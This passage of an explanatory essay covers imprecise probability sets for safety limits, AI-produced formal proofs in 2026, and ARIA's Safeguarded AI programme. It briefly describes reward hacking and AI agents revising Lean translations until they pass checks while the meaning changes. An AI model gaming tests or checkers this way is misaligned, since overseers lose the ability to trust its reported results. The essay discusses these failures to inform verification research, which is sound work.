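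No similar calculation gives the chance that the detector will miss something new. This is the probability that the alarm stays quiet given "something else", and it is unknown for the same reason as in the example of Barnard's penny. Testers can try the detector on unusual cases they have thought of, but these may not resemble the ones they haven't. For example, a gauge that measures only the water level will reveal a blocked drain but not poisoned water at the normal level. Better sensors and more varied training data let a detector notice more kinds of change, but the probability of missing something new remains unknown.

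A surprising result can also reveal a gap in a list of explanations. The food inspector had good reason to look for a third explanation, because both listed ones made five positive tests extremely unlikely. But if the inspector had assumed that careless kitchens infect 90 percent of their dishes, such a kitchen would have had a 59 percent chance of producing five positives. The result would not have seemed odd, and the inspector would have missed the contaminated strips.

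### Forecasting next year's surprises

Organisations that collect incident reports could test whether anyone can bound the probability of possibilities nobody has listed. Each would fix its categories in advance, estimate the chance that a new report will fit none of them, and give the estimate to an outside body. A year later, that body would count the reports that fitted none of the categories. If the estimate was 2 percent, there should be about 20 such reports in the next 1,000, and 100 would show that the estimate was far too low. Many organisations would have to take part, because a single one could be right by luck.

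The outside body would also record how each surprise caused harm. If nearly all the new kinds acted through quantities already in the safety models, such as a drain's flow or a pump's output, coarse descriptions of effects would cover most of what people fail to list. If many acted in ways that no model represented, engineers would have to rely on restricted surroundings and a generous ε.

A second group of participants should face paid attackers who spend a year trying to cause kinds of failure that are not in the files. If the estimates hold up in ordinary use but fail against the attackers, they would justify a stated limit for a water tank but not for a system that has to withstand an intelligent opponent.

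## Whether wide sets of probabilities still guide action

An engineer who fears that the truth lies outside a set of probabilities can always widen the set. But a set that contains the truth can still be useless, because every action may be good under some of its probabilities and bad under others, or the probabilities may continue to differ however much data arrives. Bickis, in *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference*, calls choosing the set the problematic step. The set must be large enough to start close to ignorance, but small enough to allow learning from data.

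### A hundred alarms that change nothing

In an earlier example, an alarm was 18 times as likely to sound when the tank's drain was blocked as when it was clear. Now suppose the engineer knows nothing about the drain and starts with the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 that it is blocked. Each time the alarm sounds, the odds of a blockage are multiplied by 18 for every member of the set. If it sounds in a hundred independent tests, the odds grow by a factor of more than 10¹²⁵. Yet if a member's starting odds were 1 to 10¹³⁰, its probability of a blockage is still only about 1 in 30,000. Any probability between 0 and 1 can be reached from some starting probability in the set, so the interval is still 0 to 1.

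Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley discussed it in 1991 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was not troubled by it. Walley expected only trivial conclusions from complete ignorance, because it is a trivial state of uncertainty, and thought that sets representing slightly less than complete ignorance could yield much less trivial conclusions.

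Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is harder to escape than that. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and sees 500 heads in 1,000 flips should surely conclude that the coin is close to fair, but their interval for the probability of heads on the next flip stays at 0 to 1. The philosopher James Joyce had mentioned a possible remedy, excluding members of the set that give extreme probabilities for the first flip, but Vallinder proves that it fails. Suppose every member has to start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. One member may start at 0.89, weighted as if a million earlier flips supported it. After the 1,000 real flips, it has moved only to 0.8896. Other members move even less, and every value between 0.1 and 0.9 remains in the set.

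Vallinder mainly criticizes people who use sets of probabilities to avoid going beyond their evidence. Before they have any evidence, they would have to include almost every distribution. Their probabilities would then stay at 0 to 1 on every question that their evidence doesn't settle by logic alone, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. To learn anything, they have to leave out some distributions that the evidence allows, and Vallinder thinks the choice of which to leave out is largely subjective.

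### Limiting how stubborn a member can be

Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, agrees that excluding extreme opinions misses the point and proposes excluding stubborn ones instead. Suppose a member starts with a probability γ of harm and gives that opinion the weight of λ imaginary trials. After N real trials, n of them harmful, this member's probability of harm on the next trial is

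(γλ + n)/(λ + N).

Inertia arises because λ can be as large as anyone likes. Bradley sets a maximum for λ and lets γ take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a model that Walley had developed, the imprecise Dirichlet model, in which the maximum is usually written s. The probability of harm on the next trial then lies between

n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s).

The lower limit treats all s imaginary trials as harmless, and the upper limit treats them all as harmful. With no real trials, the interval is 0 to 1, so the engineer starts as ignorant about the next trial as before but can now learn from the results. The table shows the upper limit when no trial has caused harm.

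| Trials without harm | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 10 in a million |

The user of the model has to choose s, because the trials do not determine it. Bradley regards this choice as a matter of attitude to risk, since someone who hates jumping to conclusions will pick a larger value. In the model, the order of the trials also makes no difference, so a thousand trials between April and August count fully as evidence about October, despite the autumn leaves.

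The interval is also easy to misread. It shows how much the probabilities in the set differ for the next flip, which is much less than the uncertainty about the coin's true chance of heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, with s = 2, the interval runs from 0.499 to 0.501, but a coin with a true chance of 0.52 could easily produce 500 heads. Likewise, the upper limit of 0.2 percent after 1,000 harmless trials is lower than the 0.3 percent that the rule for failure-free trials gives at 95 percent confidence.

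A value of s can also fit the facts poorly. For the water company in the previous section, the Good–Turing estimate gave a 2 percent chance that the next report would describe a new kind of incident. With s = 2 and the same 1,000 reports, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives that event an upper probability of 0.2 percent. The company would need an s of about 20 to match the Good–Turing estimate, so a value that looks cautious can amount to a strong assumption that new kinds of incident are rare.

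### A coin toss and a factory sale

More evidence can even make an interval wider. Suppose a colleague tosses a fair coin and hides the result. The factory upstream may be sold, with a probability q that nobody can justify, and the sale has nothing to do with the coin. The colleague, who knows both answers, announces that they "agree": either the coin landed heads and the factory will be sold, or it landed tails and the factory won't be. Then

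P(heads given agreement) = ½q / [½q + ½(1 − q)] = q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads, which had been exactly one half. If the colleague had announced that the answers disagree, the probability would have been 1 − q, which covers the same range. The engineer therefore knows beforehand that either announcement will widen the probability from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. This effect is called dilation.

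Dilation can make someone who acts on the worst case willing to pay to avoid information. Before the announcement, a bet on heads that wins $1.10 or loses $1 has an expected value of 5 cents. Afterwards, its worst expected result is a loss of $1, so the engineer declines it. The engineer would therefore have been willing to pay almost 5 cents not to hear the announcement. I. J. Good proved that with ordinary probabilities, free information never has a negative expected value.

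The philosopher Roger White argued that dilation counts against sets of probabilities, because the announcement seems irrelevant to the coin. But it is irrelevant only if q is exactly one half. Someone sure of the sale would rightly take it as proof of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the interval leaves out part of what the engineer has learned. Under every probability in the set, it is now certain that the coin landed heads exactly if the factory will be sold, so news of a sale would also settle how the coin landed. An engineer who kept only the interval would lose that connection.

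Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, consider two ways to avoid or reduce the problem: restricting the sets that people may use and changing the rule for updating them. Restricting the set helps in this example because, if the engineer can justify a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability of the sale, the announcement widens the probability of heads only to that range.

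### Other rules for updating

Gong and Meng (2017) show in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that changing the rule is riskier. One of their examples involves a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, and leaves open whether the coin toss and the fight are connected. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Under the usual rule, which updates each member of the set separately, the probability of heads again widens from one half to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

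An alternative called Dempster's rule divides the largest probability that any member of the set gives to "heads and agreement" (one half) by the largest that any member gives to "agreement" (1). The same calculation gives one half for tails, so the probability of heads stays at one half. But the rule also sets the boxer's chance of winning at exactly one half, although nobody knew anything about the fight. It would have done the same if the witness had reported the opposite.

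Dempster's rule can also lead to a certain loss. Three prisoners await execution, and the authorities have picked one at random for parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. Nobody knows how the guard chooses between the two names if A is the one paroled. Under Dempster's rule, A's chance of parole rises from one third to one half whichever name the guard gives. A gambler who followed the rule would sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is paroled for 35 cents, buy it back for 49 cents after the guard spoke, and lose 14 cents every time. The usual rule gives a range of 0 to one half instead, and Gong and Meng prove that it can never produce a sure loss of this kind. They also point out that dilation is fairly harmless to a gambler, who can decline the bet. That is a good reason to keep the usual rule for a safety assessment, but a controller in a moving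 car can't decline to act.

A controller may also update its set thousands of times, so it matters whether the set eventually stops changing. In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove two results about applying the same rule repeatedly. If the rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the set makes only a small change in the result, then under a mild condition on the space of outcomes the rule leaves at least one set unchanged. If the rule always brings different sets closer together by a sufficient amount, every starting set converges to the same final one. The bank's retraining in an earlier section converged for much the same reason.

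Without continuity, a set may never settle. In one of their examples, a rule moves an interval up by a fixed step until it nears the top, then moves it down. With a step of 0.1, the interval 0.7 to 0.8 moves to 0.8 to 0.9, then back, and repeats this forever.

These theorems are of limited help to an engineer because real evidence and its effect on the set vary from one update to the next. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that the same evidence seldom arrives at every step. A stable set also doesn't show that anything has been learned, since in belief inertia the interval stays at 0 to 1.

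### When doing nothing breaks the limit too

Under ARIA's limit on the upper probability of harm, a wide set of probabilities can rule out every option. Suppose the tank may have a hidden crack, and the engineer can only put the chance that it bursts this month between 0 and 5 percent with the new pump off. Running the pump adds 0.1 percentage points. A limit of 1 percent forbids both running the pump, which has an upper probability of 5.1 percent, and leaving it off, which has an upper probability of 5 percent. Draining the tank would prevent a flood but leave the fire brigade without water. If the chance of a serious fire is between 0 and 3 percent, the limit forbids draining too.

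The worst-case rule at least gives an answer, which here is to drain the tank, but it can lead to bad choices. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and someone may take a ticket that pays $1 on heads, a ticket that pays $1 on tails, or 40 cents in cash. The lowest expected value of each ticket is zero, so the rule selects the cash. Yet under every probability in the set, one of the tickets has an expected value of at least 50 cents, although which one depends on the probability.

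Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, avoids this mistake. It allows an option only if that option is the best available under at least one probability function in the set, so it rules out the cash and allows either ticket. But it does not choose between the tickets. It also allows both pumps in the two-pump example, because pump A is better if pump B's failure rate is near the top of its range and worse if that rate is near the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this indecision as an honest record of what the evidence leaves open. That is reasonable for a description of belief, but an operator still has to choose which pump to switch on.

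### Regret, and harm compared with inaction

Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret means how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have been. Regret from running pump A is largest if A's failure rate is at its highest and B's is at its lowest. The chance of failure within 24 hours is then about 6.7 percentage points higher with A than with B. The largest regret for pump B is about 5.7 points, so this rule favours B, although the worst-case rule favours A on the same numbers.

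Regret has a defect too, because it can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose the supplier also offers an untested pump C, whose hourly chance of failure is between 0 and 1 percent. C might never fail, so the largest regrets for A and B rise to about 7.0 and 8.1 points. C's largest regret is about 21 points, which rules it out, but adding it switches the recommendation from B to A.

A fourth approach is to limit the harm that an action adds compared with doing nothing, calculated separately for each member of the set. In the cracked tank example, the new pump adds 0.1 percentage points of risk under every member of the set, which is within a limit of 1 point. The risk from the crack cancels out because it is there with or without the pump. The guardrail that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proposed in 2026 also compares giving an answer with giving none.

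This seems the most useful of the alternatives for approving single actions, but only if "doing nothing" has a clear and fairly safe meaning. For a car at speed, it could mean holding the wheel still or braking. Changes that each add 0.1 points would also pass individually, even though a hundred of them can together add 10 points. The subtraction removes only uncertainty that both options share, so if the new pump might itself have a dangerous defect, the range for that defect stays in the result.

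Each of these rules can also go wrong when choices come one after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone offers a person two bets in turn on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both gains $5 for certain. But each bet has an expected loss of $10 when judged separately by its worst case, and a person who refuses both gives up the certain $5. Elga first argued that no rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both, then acknowledged in an erratum that one kind of rule does. Critics found that this rule gives odd advice in other cases.

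An engineer can avoid the mistake by evaluating the whole plan at once and keeping track of what its parts have in common. A program that allowed a different bias for each bet would fail to account for the two bets being on a single toss.

### The price of caution

The pump example gives a rough idea of how many extra failures the worst-case rule can cause. If the true failure rates are at the midpoints of their ranges, an operator who follows the rule and chooses pump A has a 4.7 percent chance of failure in 24 hours, compared with 4.2 percent for pump B, or about one extra failure in every 220 days of running. If pump B's rate is at the top of its range and pump A's is at its midpoint, choosing pump A prevents about one failure a month.

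Allowing for uncertainty had several drawbacks in the experiments described earlier. In the heated rooms that Badings, Romao and colleagues simulated, allowing for the uncertain radiators made the model 58 percent larger and the computation three minutes longer, a small increase for a guarantee that covers the whole range. In the example from Suilen, Badings and colleagues, the reward that the agent could guarantee fell by 27 percent when nature was allowed to choose after the agent. An engineer who ignored the link between two uncertainties to save computing time could lose that much guaranteed reward by protecting against a danger that doesn't exist.

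Caution had much greater drawbacks for the guardrail that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested, which blocked almost every action at its most cautious settings and lost the theorem's guarantee at intermediate ones. The drawbacks were therefore small only when physical measurements had already narrowed the set, and not when it contained a thousand equally likely theories. All these systems are small, and the drawbacks could be quite different for a power grid or a hospital.

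### Who chooses the set

If nobody can justify a single probability, the exact edges of a set may be hard to justify too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible regress, in which uncertainty about the set leads to a set of sets, and so on. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that people should stop at the first step and use a single probability. The encyclopedia's answer is that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, just as someone predicting the tides has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus.

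Choosing a set of distributions requires less knowledge than choosing a single one. The drone's designers, for example, needed only a range for its mass. The advantage is smaller when the set's bounds are hard to choose, as they were for the bank that had to allow for a panic. A set also requires the same list of outcomes and interactions as a single model.

The choice also gives power to whoever makes it. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 0.1 percent upper probability of harm per use, and a developer uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to show that a machine complies. If the model's parameter s is 10, the developer needs 9,990 trials without harm. If s is 1, it needs only 999. Cutting s by a factor of ten looks like a technical detail, but it has about the same effect as raising the regulator's limit tenfold. The body that imposes the limit should also approve the set of probabilities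 before the trials begin.

Sometimes the exact bounds don't matter. If the chance of failure within 24 hours must be no more than 7.5 percent, pump A passes as long as its highest hourly failure rate is below about 0.0032. Two engineers who disagree about whether that highest rate is 0.0025 or 0.003 can both approve the pump. If a third has reason to think it could be 0.004, they need more service records before anyone switches the pump on.

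## What cheap AI labour has speeded up, in mathematics and in modelling

If formalising the world only takes more labour and computing power than formalising mathematics, AI that supplies both should speed up both, though world models might lag behind theorems. Supporters of the second view expect mathematics to speed up without a matching gain in world modelling, because someone or something still has to look at the drain, however much labour is available. When Tegmark and Omohundro made their case in 2023, AI systems were too weak to test this prediction. By late 2026 they were strong enough for a first comparison.

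### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, received £1 million to spend five years formalising a proof in Lean, and promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

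In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced that its AI model Claude, working largely autonomously, had formalised a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard wrote in *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, that the code passed the tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement. The result showed that AI systems can formalise thousands of pages of difficult mathematics, though it added nothing to Buzzard's knowledge of numbers, since Buzzard was already 99.9 percent sure of the theorem. It is less clear whether the labour was cheap, and Buzzard wondered if Anthropic had spent more than £1 million.

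AI systems also find proofs that no human had found. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of fast calculation. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both add up one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column, but the determinant reverses the sign of half the products. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut gives its determinant in a few thousand steps, and the conjecture was that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

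Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of a grid with n rows takes at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications, where c is some positive constant. A power of n such as nᵏ equals 2^(k × log n), if the logarithm has base 2. The bound overtakes it once (log n)^(1/3) is greater than k/c, so it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, called it the most important result of the year in the field, "for now". Both companies supplied Lean versions. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that these certify the proofs to a level considerably beyond what journals normally demand.

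### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Software verification has speeded up too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which tests only the inputs the tools happen to try. The proofs show, for example, that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude had to repair bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

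*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that average almost 1.5 million lines per library. By comparison, people needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the operating-system kernel mentioned earlier.

These proofs do involve a small world model. Anthropic and Theorem worked with compiled code, the instructions that a chip carries out, so the proofs need a formal description of what each instruction does. That description is unusually easy to get right because chip designers publish what the instructions should do and then build hardware to match, so nobody has to discover the rules by experiment. A chip can still depart from those rules, as Rowhammer attacks on memory show.

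This gives the first view some support. When people build a machine to fit a written description, most of the remaining work may well be labour. This is weaker evidence about things nobody designed, or about machines whose settings no longer match the files.

### Why a fast verdict matters

How quickly AI can produce proofs depends on how quickly its attempts can be checked. Suppose an AI system gets a difficult step in a proof right once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker needs one second per attempt. On average, the system will find a correct step in under 17 minutes, or much sooner with more computers. The wrong attempts don't matter, because the checker rejects them.

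If the checker is replaced by a reviewer who recognises every correct attempt but mistakenly passes 1 percent of the wrong ones, the results are much less reliable. When only one of 1,000 attempts is correct, the reviewer passes it along with about ten wrong ones, so an attempt that passes has only about a one in eleven chance of being right. The same reviewer would be good enough for checking the work of a careful expert, who is usually right, but not for picking the best of a thousand guesses.

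Developers can also use the verdicts to train the next model. A model rewarded for code that passes tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof kernel is much harder to fool, because the code must be correct in all cases, not just the tested ones.

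Testing models against the world takes longer. An AI system might propose a thousand models of the tank's drain in an afternoon, but the 3,000 hours of meter readings in the earlier example would still take four months to collect. More drains would shorten the wait, though somebody would have to install and maintain them.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A fast proof checker checks only the statement it receives, and this weakness matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written statements miss the intended meaning. They gave AI systems 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks to translate into Lean, without proofs. Lean can check whether a translation is well formed, but not whether it means the same as the original, so they used two AI judges for that and had people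 audit samples of the verdicts.

An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed translations of 87.2 percent of the statements. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 23.8 percent of the 227 translations were well formed but wrong. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the translated conditions but lacks the identity matrix, so the translated claim is false.

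Many of the mistakes arose because the agent could read Lean's error messages and revise its translation until it passed Lean's checks, and some revisions changed the meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 well-formed translations, of which the judges accepted 45. With the error messages as its only tool, it wrote 203, of which they accepted 127. The number of acceptable translations nearly tripled, but the number that passed Lean's checks and were rejected by the judges rose from 9 to 76.

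Newer models seem to do far better, even without tools.

| System | Well formed | Confirmed errors among these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | at least 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | at least 0.5% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the newer models. When the judges rejected a translation by the GPT-5.2 agent, people reviewed it. For the newer models, the reviewers were AIs, which had missed about one error in six in an earlier trial. One of them was Claude Opus 5.5, which was checking its own work. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations. Even so, the drop is large, and it suggests that better AI can reduce translation errors as well as find proofs.

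Harder material may still be mistranslated. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19 percent of one leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. Its example is the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that there is a point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point y. If a translation swaps the order of "there is a point x" and "every point y", the claim becomes that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high. Lean accepts both versions, although the second is trivially true because x can be y itself.

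Programs have the same problem. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs included a guarantee about the result that referred to a separately written specification, and 94.7 percent included no guarantee about the result. The method did not require such guarantees, so the mistake is to read "verified" as "correct". Many of the programs may well have worked.

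Their own method requires every program to refer to a specification, but 11.5 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8 percent on another. A specification can be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification says only that the answer is at least zero. A program that always returns zero would pass. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't prove that the specification was to blame.

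Mathematicians can contain this problem better than modellers can. To trust the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a person has to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which are short. The 29,500 intermediate theorems don't need this review, because even if one of them differs from what its author intended, the kernel still confirms that together they prove the final statement. But in a proof about a power grid, every protection setting is an assumption that the kernel doesn't check, so somebody has to compare each one with the equipment.

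Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells help with both, but the error rates support their argument.

### Models scored on data they have not seen

Modellers have a partial substitute for a proof checker, which is to score a model on how well it predicts data they held back. In 2025, a team at Google described a system in which a language model writes a scientific program, scores it, and keeps rewriting the versions that do best. Fourteen of its programs forecast American COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The system also produced 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-designed methods on a public leaderboard.

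So cheap AI labour does improve models when there is something to score them against. But held-out data differ from a proof kernel in two ways that matter for safety. The first is that a model can score well on held-out data by luck. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions. At least one can be expected to get 17 or more right, and a system that keeps the highest scorer will keep a guesser. A fresh set of questions would expose it, but new data about the world take time to arrive.

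The other difference is coverage. A good score on last winter's admissions shows that a program works in conditions like last winter's, but a safety proof often concerns an action that nobody has taken. Earlier sections gave the examples of a cell whose genes an experimenter deletes and a bank whose customers panic. Even in familiar conditions, held-out scores can be far from perfect. CellGemma, the December 2026 model of how cells respond, recovered about half of the achievable signal.

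AI has had a clearer effect on how fast existing models run. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (September 2026) reported that an internal AI model had made more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules about four times faster on average, after less than four weeks of work. A computer can measure speed immediately and compare a faster program's output with the original's. Neither test shows whether a designed protein will attach to its target in a cell. To test this, Anthropic announced a competition with laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs.

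The best evidence on scientific work in general comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The 637 scientists surveyed in the United States and Britain estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu, describes a gap between what scientists can predict and what they can validate. Hall makes a similar point about the same study in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

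We would expect a growing backlog if AI produced ideas faster than laboratories could test them, but the backlog is weak evidence that testing cannot speed up. The scientists reported their own impressions, a quarter of them saw the opposite, and a backlog can grow even while laboratories run more experiments. Laboratories might also catch up by using more robots or by having AI choose the most informative experiments. Supporters of the first view could fairly say that modelling is following mathematics after a delay.

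To tell a delay from a lasting difference, it would help to see whether the backlog shrinks as laboratories automate and whether AI-written models start passing blind tests on new interventions, such as those proposed earlier for grids and cells. A proof about a model can take only days, but those tests would take at least a season or a round of experiments.

### Cyc and Lean's library

An earlier attempt to formalise the world by sheer labour was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense in a logical language. Lenat thought that computers failed at ordinary reasoning because they lacked facts too obvious for anyone to put in an encyclopedia. Over the following decades, Cyc grew to more than 20 million rules and facts, many of them entered by hand. It found some commercial uses but never became the general reasoner that Lenat had hoped for.

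Lean's mathematics library also grew through patient work by many people. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts how teams of volunteers filled in the details of several large projects, and how new versions of Lean kept breaking older work until the language stabilised. The kernel can check a proof no matter which volunteer submits it, and others can then build on it without rereading it. Claude's new work on Fermat's Last Theorem covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, which was enough because four mathematicians had already formalised the theorem for a class of primes that includes the smaller odd ones.

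Nobody could check Cyc's entries this way. "Water flows downhill" is false of pumped water, and every such rule needs exceptions that its author may not think of. Software could find contradictions between entries but could not determine which entry was true. Cyc's developers divided the entries into contexts called microtheories, and required consistency within each context but not across the whole collection.

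The comparison is limited evidence, because Lenat's team had far less labour and computing power than AI developers have now, and all of common sense is a much larger subject than one pump. Reviewers of Lean's library also have to judge whether its definitions are useful and faithful, which the kernel can't do. Buzzard still plans to add basic objects of modern number theory to the library and to write a guide to the modern proof for human readers, even though Anthropic's 13.4 million lines already exist. Still, Cyc shows that work on describing the world accumulates more slowly when nobody can easily check each contribution.

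In the original thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, from 2024, Dalrymple argued that early AI researchers were mistaken in trying to hard-code a language for describing the world, because the world's complexity is endless. The programme would instead build a general framework in which experts and AI systems could write many kinds of model and connect them. A lockdown in an epidemic model, for example, would change the demand for electricity in a model of the power grid. Every guarantee would depend on these models, so human teams would have to audit them.

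### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, is the largest test of these ideas so far. The plan in 2024 was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would predict the consequences of another AI's actions and allow only those within agreed safety limits. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, in which AI improved on existing operations and came with a numerical safety guarantee. Such a demonstration would answer critics who think nobody can write a formal definition of real-world safety.

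In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to one organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple told ARIA that each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Even without the money, AI models now seemed likely to gain many of the abilities it was meant to produce, and Dalrymple thought that probably none of the applicants would have won the award. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's mathematical tools.

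Dalrymple argued for extending those tools to software and hardware because AI might change society sooner than expected. The programme therefore needed results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than elsewhere. Dalrymple also argued that people would need better ways to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

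ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. On the programme's page, it again cited the speed of AI progress, and added that dangerous AI capabilities had become openly available. The original demonstrations were meant to show a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but that argument had less force once such systems were public. Physical projects that were under way could finish, and one is still modelling the supply of medicines after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry.

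Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director and published the new thesis in May 2026. Another reason for the change, according to Ammann, is that governments are now less likely to agree on a gatekeeper system in time, so the programme will aim to make society more resilient instead. ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million. In its current call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles, and an outside team will attack each verified system.

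ARIA cancelled the larger physical demonstrations before anyone had run them, so we can't conclude from this history that modelling the world was too hard, and ARIA has not said that it was. Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. The stated preference for faster feedback fits the explanation given here for why software has advanced quickly. A team can attack a firewall and repair it within eight weeks, but learning how a grid behaves in every season takes longer.

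Ammann is more cautious about scientific models in the new thesis. For fields such as climate, epidemiology and economics, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann writes that the programme may need richer ways to represent uncertainty and "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Suppose an epidemic model predicts 500 new hospital patients a week, and a hospital's staffing model is based on at most 300. A checker can find the conflict without knowing how many patients will come. If both models use 300, they are consistent, but the hospital may still run out of beds if that figure is too low.
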